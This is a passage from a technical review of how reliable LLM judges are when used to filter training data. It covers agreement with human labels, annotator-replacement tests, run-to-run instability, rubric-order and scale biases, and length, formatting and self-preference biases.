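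The classifiers' correlations with the human labels were between 0.72 and 0.74, slightly higher than those of the judges they had learned from. Part of the gain came from the classifiers' continuous scores, which can separate documents that a judge gives the same whole-number score.

### The limit that human disagreement sets

A correlation of 0.70 could be close to the best possible result or well short of it, depending on how well one person's scores would correlate with the combined scores of others. Ali and colleagues do not report that figure.

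Suppose each sample has one right decision, keep or reject, and each person makes it 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with any one person on only 90% of samples. Two people would agree with each other on 82%, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If the developer uses the majority decision of three people as the label, the labels are right 97% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with 97% of them.

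Under these assumptions, a judge that agrees with a single annotator on 85% of samples is right on about 94%, because some of the disagreements are the annotator's mistakes. The calculation fails if the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes. For example, if both tend to miss a wrong date in a fluent answer, they agree more often even though the judge is no more accurate.

Real annotators can disagree much more than this. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) used a dataset in which 13 trained annotators had graded the quality of prompts from 1 to 5. Their scores for the same prompt differed by 0.84 points on average, and the average correlation between annotators was 0.41. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the human scores, which would look poor without the correlation between annotators for comparison.

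Before attributing low agreement to the judge, a developer should check the human labels. The annotators may have misread the guidelines, as in the JQL pilot, or may lack the knowledge to do the task. The rubric may also leave too much open to interpretation. More annotator training or a clearer rubric can improve both the labels and any judge that uses the same rubric.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

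Calderon and colleagues argue that a judge need not match the human labels perfectly. It has to represent the group about as well as another annotator would. Their alternative annotator test needs at least three people to grade the same 50 to 100 samples, and it works like this for 1-to-5 scores:

1. Leave out one annotator, j.
2. For each sample, calculate how far the judge's score is from the scores of the remaining people, using the root mean squared difference. Do the same for annotator j.
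3. Let ρ_judge be the share of samples on which the judge is at least as close to the others as annotator j is, and let ρ_j be the share on which annotator j is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a statistical test to decide whether ρ_judge > ρ_j − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the judge.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

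Suppose three people give a sample 2, 4 and 4, and the judge gives it a 4. When the first person is left out, the judge matches the other two exactly and the first person is two points away from them, so the judge is closer. When either of the others is left out, the judge and that annotator tie because they gave the same score.

The allowance ε makes the test easier to pass than it may sound. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. With the expert setting and enough samples, the judge can pass even if it is further from the group than the expert on 35% of samples and closer on only 20%.

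The researchers tried six language models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On the prompt-quality data, GPT-4o-mini won against 12 of the 13 annotators and GPT-4o against nine, while the other four models failed. On SummEval, where three experts had graded summaries from 1 to 5, no model passed with plain instructions. When the researchers added four graded examples to the prompt and tested on samples of 100, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro won against more than half of the annotators on average.

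The method also had a weakness on SummEval. Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing judges by the average of ρ_judge over all annotators. This average was highest for a small Mistral model, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this partly to an uneven mix of scores, which also makes raw agreement misleading, and they offer a variant of the test that adjusts for it.

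The test also requires the same people to grade all the samples, which is often impractical. Its successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), drops this requirement. It draws a random set of samples and three human scores for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's score. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement and repeats the process many times. The judge passes if the test rules out, at the 5% level, a fall in alpha of more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − α). If people have an alpha of 0.6, for example, it may fall by at most 0.04.

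Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Results varied widely by task, with every judge passing on one set of restaurant reviews and none on a set about persuasion. In most of the standard-prompt passes, replacing a person with the judge did not lower alpha. About 100 samples were often enough.

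Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts on one dataset of small photographs because it had independent correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing the test means little if people barely agree. The test allows a larger fall in alpha when people disagree more, and in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha dropped below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2. The older test tends to fail judges when people disagree widely, because a judge then rarely wins clearly against any of them.

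Both tests compare a judge with the available annotators, so they can't detect a mistake that the judge and all the annotators make. They also measure whether a judge could replace one annotator, not how many bad samples it would let into a training set. A judge can pass and still be systematically wrong about a rare type of sample.

### Samples with more than one defensible score

So far each person has given each sample a single score, but some samples reasonably fit more than one. The answer that dates Brazil's independence to 1889 could reasonably get a 4 or a 3 on the GigaVerbo rubric. Two people who would both accept either score may choose different ones, and the data will then show a disagreement they don't have.

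*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual "forced choice", where raters pick a single score, with asking them to mark every score they consider reasonable. The paper proves that researchers cannot infer the fuller answers from the single scores unless the instructions tell raters how to choose when several scores fit.

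The same set of recorded scores can reflect different levels of disagreement among raters. Suppose half the raters give the Brazil answer a 3 and half give it a 4. If they would all accept either score, nobody would object to keeping the sample at a cut-off of 3.5. But half would object if each rater accepted only the score they gave.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge, because a judge may settle such cases differently from people. In experiments with 11 grading tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge chosen for its agreement with forced choices could perform up to 31% worse than the judge their own method selected. An earlier version of the paper, with eight models, gives an example from toxicity grading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked best by forced choice, and Mistral Small ranked second worst. When Guerdan and colleagues measured the judges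 against the fuller answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions on what to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's.

These figures depend partly on simulation. The datasets had only single human choices, so the researchers simulated the fuller human answers under a range of assumptions about how people choose. They based that range on the judges, which could be asked for both single choices and fuller answers. The 31% is therefore better evidence that the problem can be serious than of how serious it usually is.

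They first recommend writing instructions that settle unclear cases, such as a rule that would cap the Brazil answer at 3. If no such rule is possible, raters can mark all reasonable scores, and the developer can decide whether to keep a sample when only some of those scores are above the cut-off. If a project already has ordinary labels, it may be enough to have people grade a small part of the data both ways. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as full data.

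### When the second opinion comes from another model

Human grading is slow, and some developers check their judge against another language model instead. *From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) describes a training dataset of 2,871 records of AI agents carrying out tasks, which the judge, GLM-5.2, selected from 4,413. To validate the judge without human labels, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol judge 100 randomly chosen records by the same criteria. The two models agreed on 91%.

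This is much better than the 92% agreement in the first example. GLM-5.2 kept 65% of the full set. If both models kept about that share of the 100 records, chance agreement would be 54.5% and kappa would be about 0.80. The sample is small, though, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%.

The researchers accurately describe the comparison as a measure of how much the choice of judge matters. They also take it as support for using the judge as a practical filter, which goes further than the evidence. If both models accept a certain kind of bad record, they will agree on every record of that kind. The comparison shows only that the two models' rates of agreement with people on these 100 records would be within nine percentage points of each other, so both rates could be 95% or both could be 60%.

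Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. When two judges reach opposite yes-or-no decisions, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 9% of records, their average error rate is at least 4.5%. Those records also give a developer a short list for a person to read first.

The JQL results suggest that judges can agree with each other more than they agree with people. Scores from the three chosen judges correlated at 0.83 with each other and at 0.68 to 0.70 with the human labels. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different documents. A developer who had only the 0.83 would probably have overestimated how well all three judges matched the human labels.

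Corrêa and colleagues report no human labels for the GigaVerbo instruction filter. The JQL study provides some indirect evidence about their judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which ranked sixth of the twelve, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64 on the Portuguese translations. That result is relevant to the group's web corpus, where the same judge graded educational value by similar criteria. It is weak evidence of how well the judge grades adherence to instructions, because a model can recognise a useful school text without noticing that an answer follows only half of its instruction.

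## Errors that come from the scale and the prompt

A judge can give the same sample a 3 in one call and a 4 in the next, or a different score because the developer listed the rubric's levels in another order. Comparisons with human labels usually don't account for these errors, because they treat the score as a fixed property of the sample. To find them, researchers keep the sample the same, change one thing about the grading set-up, and count how many scores change.

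### The same call, repeated

A judge can score the same item differently even when the prompt and settings stay the same. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open judges three times each under identical conditions and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha. On SummaC, a benchmark that asks whether a summary is faithful to its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3. On MT-Bench, where the judges chose between two conversations, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Other tasks produce steadier scores. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored answers to factual questions five times and gave between 86% and 90% of them the same score every time.

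Much of this variation comes from sampling, in which the model chooses each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Repeated calls to hosted models often give different results even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts, and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 5%. A likely cause is that servers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences depend on which requests share a batch, though Ayyagari did not test this.

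When a judge scores the same samples repeatedly, its verdicts change on only a minority of them. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 4.9% of Arena-Hard verdicts overall, but on about 40% for the items where its verdict ever changed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports the same pattern for a specialised grading model that gives a probability of "met" or "unmet". Over five passes, its verdict changed only where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

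A stable total can hide these changes. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that an unchanged rerun altered the outcome for 21% of prompts while the overall score moved by about a point. Likewise, a developer who grades a dataset twice could keep the same share of samples each time but select different samples.

### A sample just below the cut-off

Suppose that, over many calls, a judge gives a sample a 2 in 6% of them, a 3 in 48% and a 4 in 46%. The mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation is 0.6. By the judge's own average, a cut-off of 3.5 should remove the sample, but a single call keeps it whenever the score happens to be a 4. If the developer averages n independent calls, the standard deviation of the average is 0.6/√n, so the chance of keeping the sample falls slowly:

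| Calls | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of keeping the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 46% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 6% |

Averaging nine calls costs nine times as much as making one and still gives the wrong result almost a third of the time, because the cut-off is only half a standard deviation above the mean. For a sample with a mean of 2.5 and the same spread, the average of nine calls would almost never exceed the cut-off, and a single call rarely would.

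Averaging more calls also brings the result closer to the judge's mean, which may not be the right score. If people would give this sample a 4, averaging a hundred calls makes it almost certain that the sample will be wrongly removed.

The developer can avoid the extra calls if the judge writes its score before any reasoning, as in the GigaVerbo format, because the weighted mean from one call is close to the average score from many calls. One call is not enough when the judge reasons first, because its reasoning may differ from call to call.

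### Giving more calls to uncertain samples

If a developer does repeat calls, spreading them evenly wastes many on samples that always get the same score. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose a method called ROBIN, which always sends the next call to the sample with the largest value of

σᵢ² / nᵢ

where σᵢ² is the variance of the judge's scores for sample i and nᵢ is the number of calls it has had. Each sample ends up with calls in proportion to its variance, so one with a standard deviation of 0.6 gets nine times as many as one with 0.2. Developers don't know the variances in advance. A second version, ROBIN-HOOD, therefore starts with an equal number of calls for every sample, estimates the variances from those, and then follows the same rule using a cautious upper estimate of each.

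Saha and colleagues collected 30 scores per instruction-response pair from each of two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, for 1,000 pairs. They simulated further calls by drawing from these scores, and measured the largest error in any pair's estimated mean score. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, their method, ROBIN-HOOD, had a largest error of 0.27 with 50,000 calls. Dividing calls evenly among the pairs gave 0.41 with 50,000 calls and 0.29 with 100,000. Saha and colleagues conclude that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many calls, which is true for four of the eight combinations of judge and quality they tested. In the other four, 100,000 evenly divided calls were somewhat more accurate than ROBIN-HOOD's 50,000.

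This method needs too many calls for most data filters. It averaged 50 calls per sample, about 20 of them before it began to adapt. For the 500,000 samples that Corrêa and colleagues graded, the first stage alone would take ten million calls. Its aim also differs from a filter's, since it reduces the largest error wherever that occurs. A sample with erratic scores around 1.5 would get many calls, although any cut-off in use would remove it. Saha and colleagues suggest concentrating on cases near a decision boundary as future work. A developer could do a crude version now by grading every sample once and repeating the call only for those that score 3 or 4.

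### Order, symbols and reference answers

Ant Group researchers Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested changes to the rubric that should make no difference. They used five judges and four sets of instructions with responses, the largest being BiGGen Bench, with 2,780 responses. The ordinary prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5. The altered prompts listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. A further prompt added a model answer labelled as worth 5. These are the shares of BiGGen Bench scores that changed:

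| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Answer worth 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |

These figures probably include some ordinary variation, because Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero but did not repeat the unaltered prompt. They are also higher than the share of filter decisions that would change. Most changed scores moved by one level, and with a cut-off of 3.5, a one-level move changes the decision only if it is between 3 and 4.

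The changes barely affected agreement with human scores. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed almost half of Qwen3-8B's scores, yet its Spearman correlation with human scores went from 0.51 to 0.52. The two prompts were about equally good, but they would have selected noticeably different samples for the filtered dataset. A developer who compares prompts only by correlation could miss this difference.

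Symbols may matter partly because language models favour some numbers over others. Asato et al. (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure this preference by asking a judge for random numbers, then adjust its score probabilities to correct for it. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests whether the numbers matter by shifting a five-level scale to 0–4, 2–6 or 3–7. It corrects the scores by subtracting a second model's preferences from the judge's. Both corrections need access to token probabilities.

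The example answer labelled 5 changed the most scores, but many of the changes were improvements, and it gave some of the highest agreement with people on both datasets that had human scores. Example answers labelled 1 to 4 were riskier because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give other responses a similar score. An example labelled 3 could therefore lower good samples' scores below a cut-off of 3.5. Li and colleagues had begun the work after noticing in practice that a single example of a 4-point answer shifted a judge's scores for unrelated responses.

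An earlier grade left in the prompt can also change a judge's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), such a grade lowered scores by an average of 0.23 points among cases away from the top of a five-point scale, though scores from two Llama models barely changed. Developers who grade public datasets should therefore remove any ratings that came with the samples from the prompt.

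### Separating score from position

When a judge gives many 5s and the rubric lists 5 last, the scores alone can't show whether it favours high scores or the last option. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated the two with a method they call balanced permutation. They graded each sample ten times with ten orders of the levels:

1. five orders that start at a different level each time and run upwards, such as 1-2-3-4-5 and 2-3-4-5-1;
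2. five that run downwards in the same way, such as 5-4-3-2-1 and 4-3-2-1-5.

Each score then appears exactly twice in each position. A judge that always gives a 5 will therefore choose each position 20% of the time, and so will a judge that scores every sample correctly. Any departure from 20% must be caused by the position.

Xu and colleagues tested six open judges on four datasets of conversations, stories and summaries. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time and the last 17%, while GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference. When levels are listed from 1 to 5, a preference for the last option moves borderline samples above the cut-off, and a preference for the first moves them below it. For most judges, the preference for a position was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine.

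When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the order of six criteria for stories and four for summaries, then compared each criterion's average score across positions. Position affected that average in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.8 for Qwen3.5-9B on the summaries.

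### Turning the scale upside down

A judge should follow the description of each level, whatever number the developer attaches to it. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this by reversing the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They converted each reversed score s back to the usual scale as 6 − s, so a judge that followed the descriptions would have the same final score under both versions.

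Some scores would differ anyway, because repeated runs differ. To allow for this, Kim and colleagues also ran the ordinary rubric a second time and calculated

Δ = A_floor − A_flip

A_floor is the share of samples with the same score in both ordinary runs, and A_flip is the share with the same score in an ordinary run and a converted reversed run. Δ is the disagreement that remains after subtracting what repetition alone produces. These are the results for four of the seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries:

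| Judge | A_flip | A_floor | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.652 | 0.901 | 0.249 |

A_flip counts score changes caused by reversing the scale together with changes that come from a judge's ordinary inconsistency. GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B do equally well on it, but Gemma almost always repeats its own scores, so the reversal caused nearly all its changes, while most of GPT-5.4's would have happened anyway. GPT-OSS-120B has a much worse A_flip than Gemma but is less than half as sensitive to the direction of the scale.

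Across five benchmarks, Δ was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations. In 30 of them it was above 0.02, Kim and colleagues' threshold for a notable effect. It was highest, at 0.33, for Gemma-4-31B on MT-Bench, which used a ten-point scale. The subtraction is imperfect because reversing the rubric may make the scores noisier. When they repeated the reversed run for GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval and used the average of the two repeat rates, Δ fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

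The effect also varied with what the judge was grading. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least sensitive when checking a summary's facts against its source and most sensitive when grading coherence or relevance. GPT-OSS-120B's instruction-following scores changed only slightly more under reversal than when the grading was simply repeated, which is mildly encouraging for filters that select for instruction adherence.

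A project may score educational value on a scale where high is good and toxicity on one where high is bad. A judge that tends to give high numbers will then be lenient on educational value and harsh on toxicity.

### Leniency and bunching

Some judges score everything higher or lower than others do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, using the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. That gap of 219 points would be almost nine-tenths of a level on a scale of 1 to 5. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation did not show which judge was harsh.

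A judge's leniency can have a large effect at a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with the human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. Repeating the calls does not help, because leniency stays much the same from run to run. For the eleven judges that Sunkavalli tested at both temperature zero and 0.7, the average score moved by no more than nine points out of 1,000. But leniency can change abruptly with a new version of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had, so a developer who switched versions halfway through a dataset would in effect be applying two different cut-offs.

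A judge can also bunch its scores in one part of the scale. In Li and colleagues' main test, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses, and GPT-4o favoured 4. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on MT-Bench averaged 9.58 out of 10. When most scores are 4s and 5s, a cut-off of 3.5 removes little, and a cut-off of 4.5 relies on the difference between a 4 and a 5. If a judge scores in whole numbers and gives half of all samples a 5, no cut-off can select the best tenth.

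Other judges avoid the ends of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) studies this in the scoring of clinical tests. Sunkavalli's judges seemed to do it too, scoring the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 too low. Part of this compression is a statistical artefact. An essay in the top fifth is probably there partly because its human score was generous, so another grader of any kind would tend to score it lower. Sunkavalli checked four sets of English essays that each had two independent human scores. The compression was real on two sets, absent on one and reversed on the last. Where it is real, subtracting a constant from every score won't correct it, because the error depends on how good the sample is.

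### What permutation, averaging and anchors achieve

Grading each sample under several orders of the rubric and averaging the results reduces position effects. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders with ten calls in the usual order. The balanced orders gave clearly higher correlations with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, with gains of up to 0.08, and were never clearly worse. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave over a single call, and five gave 87%. Ten calls in one order gave only 8%, partly because the judges ran at temperature zero and returned mostly the same scores each time. Randomly chosen orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

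Grading each sample in three orders triples the compute needed for grading. By the earlier estimate of judging speed, that would add roughly 240 GPU-hours for GigaVerbo's 500,000 graded samples, far less than the group used to generate text. Grading each sample once, in a random order, adds no compute. Individual scores remain noisy, and Li and colleagues found that random orders often lowered accuracy slightly, but the position effect no longer biases the whole dataset in the same direction.

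Averaging an ordinary score with a reversed one doubles the number of judge calls, and the benefit is less certain. Kim and colleagues found that it brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, although the largest gain in rank correlation was 0.04. They then compared it with a fairer baseline, two calls in the same direction. Across 20 settings, the mixture never clearly beat both two ordinary calls and two reversed calls. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, the mixture was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary calls but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones. In that case, most of the gain probably came from the judge working better with the reversed scale. Kim and colleagues point out that averaging would fully cancel the bias only if the two directions produced equal and opposite errors.

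Changing the prompt's wording takes less compute, but most of the changes tested did little. When Xu and colleagues told the judges to ignore the order of the options, the position effect barely changed. Asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by 34% and only made the prompt longer. Because mid-scale reference answers pulled scores in Li and colleagues' tests, a developer who adds such examples should put them at both ends and check that the scores in between have not shifted.

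Fixed samples can also reveal a change in the judge. Sunkavalli had the old and new versions of a judge grade the same 20 essays and compared the paired scores. This was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays. The check requires no human labels, but it can only show whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient. You need human scores for the same samples to tell whether it was too harsh to begin with.

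## Errors that come from the text and its author

A judge may score one of two equally good answers higher because it is longer, has bullet points or came from a model related to the judge. A test for these errors changes the text and keeps the prompt the same, whereas Kim and colleagues reversed the scale and kept the text. Changing only one feature is hard because longer answers are often more complete, and a strong model's own answers are often better than those of other models.

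### Length and completeness

The GigaVerbo rubric asks for complete responses, so a judge that follows it will give longer ones higher scores on average. A correlation between length and score is therefore not enough to show bias. A developer can learn more by grading two altered versions of each response. Padding adds words without adding information, while truncation removes both. Averaged over many samples,

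padding effect = s(padded) − s(original)

truncation effect = s(original) − s(truncated)

A judge that rewards completeness has a positive truncation effect and a padding effect of zero or less. If both effects are positive, the judge also rewards length itself. Padding should lower the score of the answer about Brazil's independence, because the user asked for exactly three sentences.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues identified verbosity bias, a judge's preference for longer answers even when they are no better, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Newer judges differ widely in how much they favour length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik had five models compare 50 answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, and counted a tie as the right verdict. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was 0.44 for Llama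 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer stopped partway through, and every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. All five could therefore recognise a complete answer, but three also seemed to reward extra words. However, some of the expanded answers may have contained useful detail, in which case preferring them was not a mistake.

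In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by padding the worse answer. They had GPT-4o plant an error in one of two answers, then stretched the flawed answer to about twice its length without changing its meaning. A judge passed only if it chose the correct answer both before and after the padding. On 245 hard items, the best and worst of seven judges were 74 percentage points apart. This gap is larger than usual because the researchers had picked items that at least one judge got wrong.

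These experiments used comparisons, whereas most filters grade one sample at a time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that judges penalised poor answers more consistently when scoring them one at a time, and that judges comparing answers often favoured worse ones that were wordy or assertive. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used scores from 1 to 10 in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. Making answers wordier lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 8.78, while adding a factual error lowered it to 4.00.

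This is encouraging, but GPT-4o had already scored the 50 original answers highly, so padding could hardly raise their scores. Padding might help a mediocre answer near a filter's cut-off more. Gao and colleagues also say they kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge gave it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 4.00 for the answers with factual errors.

*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) did find higher single scores for longer texts. GPT-4o graded responses for empathy, and among responses to the same prompt, its score rose by 0.0067 points per word, or about one point per 150 words. In the study's main comparison, a Gemma model's scores for cognitive empathy fell by 0.40 points after the researchers suppressed some of its internal signals for empathy. Adjusting for length reduced the fall to 0.13 points, small enough to be due to chance. A separate classifier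 that scored the same responses did not reward length.

Statistically adjusting for length can also mislead, because length may merely correlate with the real cause. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two Gemma judges and found that text length was among the best predictors of the gap between their scores. The researchers then shortened 24 texts by about 30%, keeping every technical claim and number, and had both judges grade them again. The gap barely changed, so something else about the longer texts must have caused it. This doesn't show whether either judge rewards length.

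A developer who can't rewrite the answers can compare existing ones of similar length. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical models, the judge Qwen3.8-27B chose a new model's answer over its rival's on 52.8% of all questions, but on only 48.1% of those where the answers were within 20% of each other in length. Matching can leave little data. For four other models in the study, only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions had answers of similar length.

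### Formatting

Soumik found that formatting had a larger effect than length. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

Markdown can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for every model judge except GPT-4o. The sample is small, but the difference is large for most of the model judges.

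GigaVerbo's rubric mentions formatting only at level 5. A judge biased toward Markdown could therefore score a correct answer in plain prose 4 instead of 5, even if the answer doesn't need headings or bullet points, such as a three-sentence explanation for a ten-year-old. A score of 4 passes a cut-off of 3.5 but fails one of 4.5.

Web pages may also contain text that someone wrote to influence an automated grader.

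### Why a judge might favour its own text

When a model gives its own answers higher scores than other models' answers, there are several possible explanations:

- **Recognition.** The judge can tell that it wrote the text and favours it for that reason.
- **Predictability.** The judge favours text that it finds easy to predict, and its own text usually is.
- **Quality.** The judge's answers are better, so they deserve higher scores.

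In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned models to be better or worse at identifying their own text. With 500 training examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could identify it more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. They also fine-tuned models on other properties of the text to check that fine-tuning alone did not explain the result.

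Predictability has a standard measure called perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Lower values mean more predictable text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity. Judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, whether or not they had written either answer. On this account, a judge would also favour a stranger's text if it were equally predictable.

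To test the quality explanation, researchers need an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses trusted "gold" scores and measures self-preference as the judge's score for its own response minus the gold score. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 4.2 and another model's answers 3.8. If the gold averages are 4.1 and 3.7, the judge scores both 0.1 points too high, and the 0.4-point gap reflects a real difference in quality.

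Labels that say who wrote a text can also bias a judge's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own text an average of 5.16 when a label correctly named them as the author and 4.60 when it named another model. The text was the same in both cases, so predictability can't explain the difference. After the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, they found no significant self-preference apart from the effect of the labels. Developers can avoid that effect by leaving authors' names out of the grading prompt.

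### Self-preference on checkable instructions

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where software can determine the right verdict. One was IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other was LiveCodeBench, where programs have to pass a series of tests. Each judge saw an answer and one requirement, and decided whether the answer met it. For each judge, the researchers calculated

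ratio = share of its own failures that it wrongly passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

If a judge wrongly passes 13% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures, its ratio is 1.3. A judge that is equally lenient to everyone has a ratio of 1. Pombal and colleagues also calculated a family version, with the judge's relatives in place of the judge itself. These are the results for the Qwen judges and GPT-5:

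| Judge | IFEval, own answers | IFEval, relatives | LiveCodeBench, own answers | LiveCodeBench, relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.06 | 1.07 | 2.21 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.16 | 20.15 | 11.91 |

Self-preference on IFEval was mostly small. Only two of the twelve judges, one of them Qwen3-235B, had a ratio clearly above 1 for their own answers. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 0.5 to 2.5.

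GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code could arise because a strong programmer's mistakes are hard for any judge to notice. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was still 5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 against GPT-OSS-120B and 12 against Qwen3-235B, so difficulty does not explain all of it. The rest could still arise without favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program may misunderstand it in the same way when it grades one, and so accept its own wrong program. The comparison does not rule this out.

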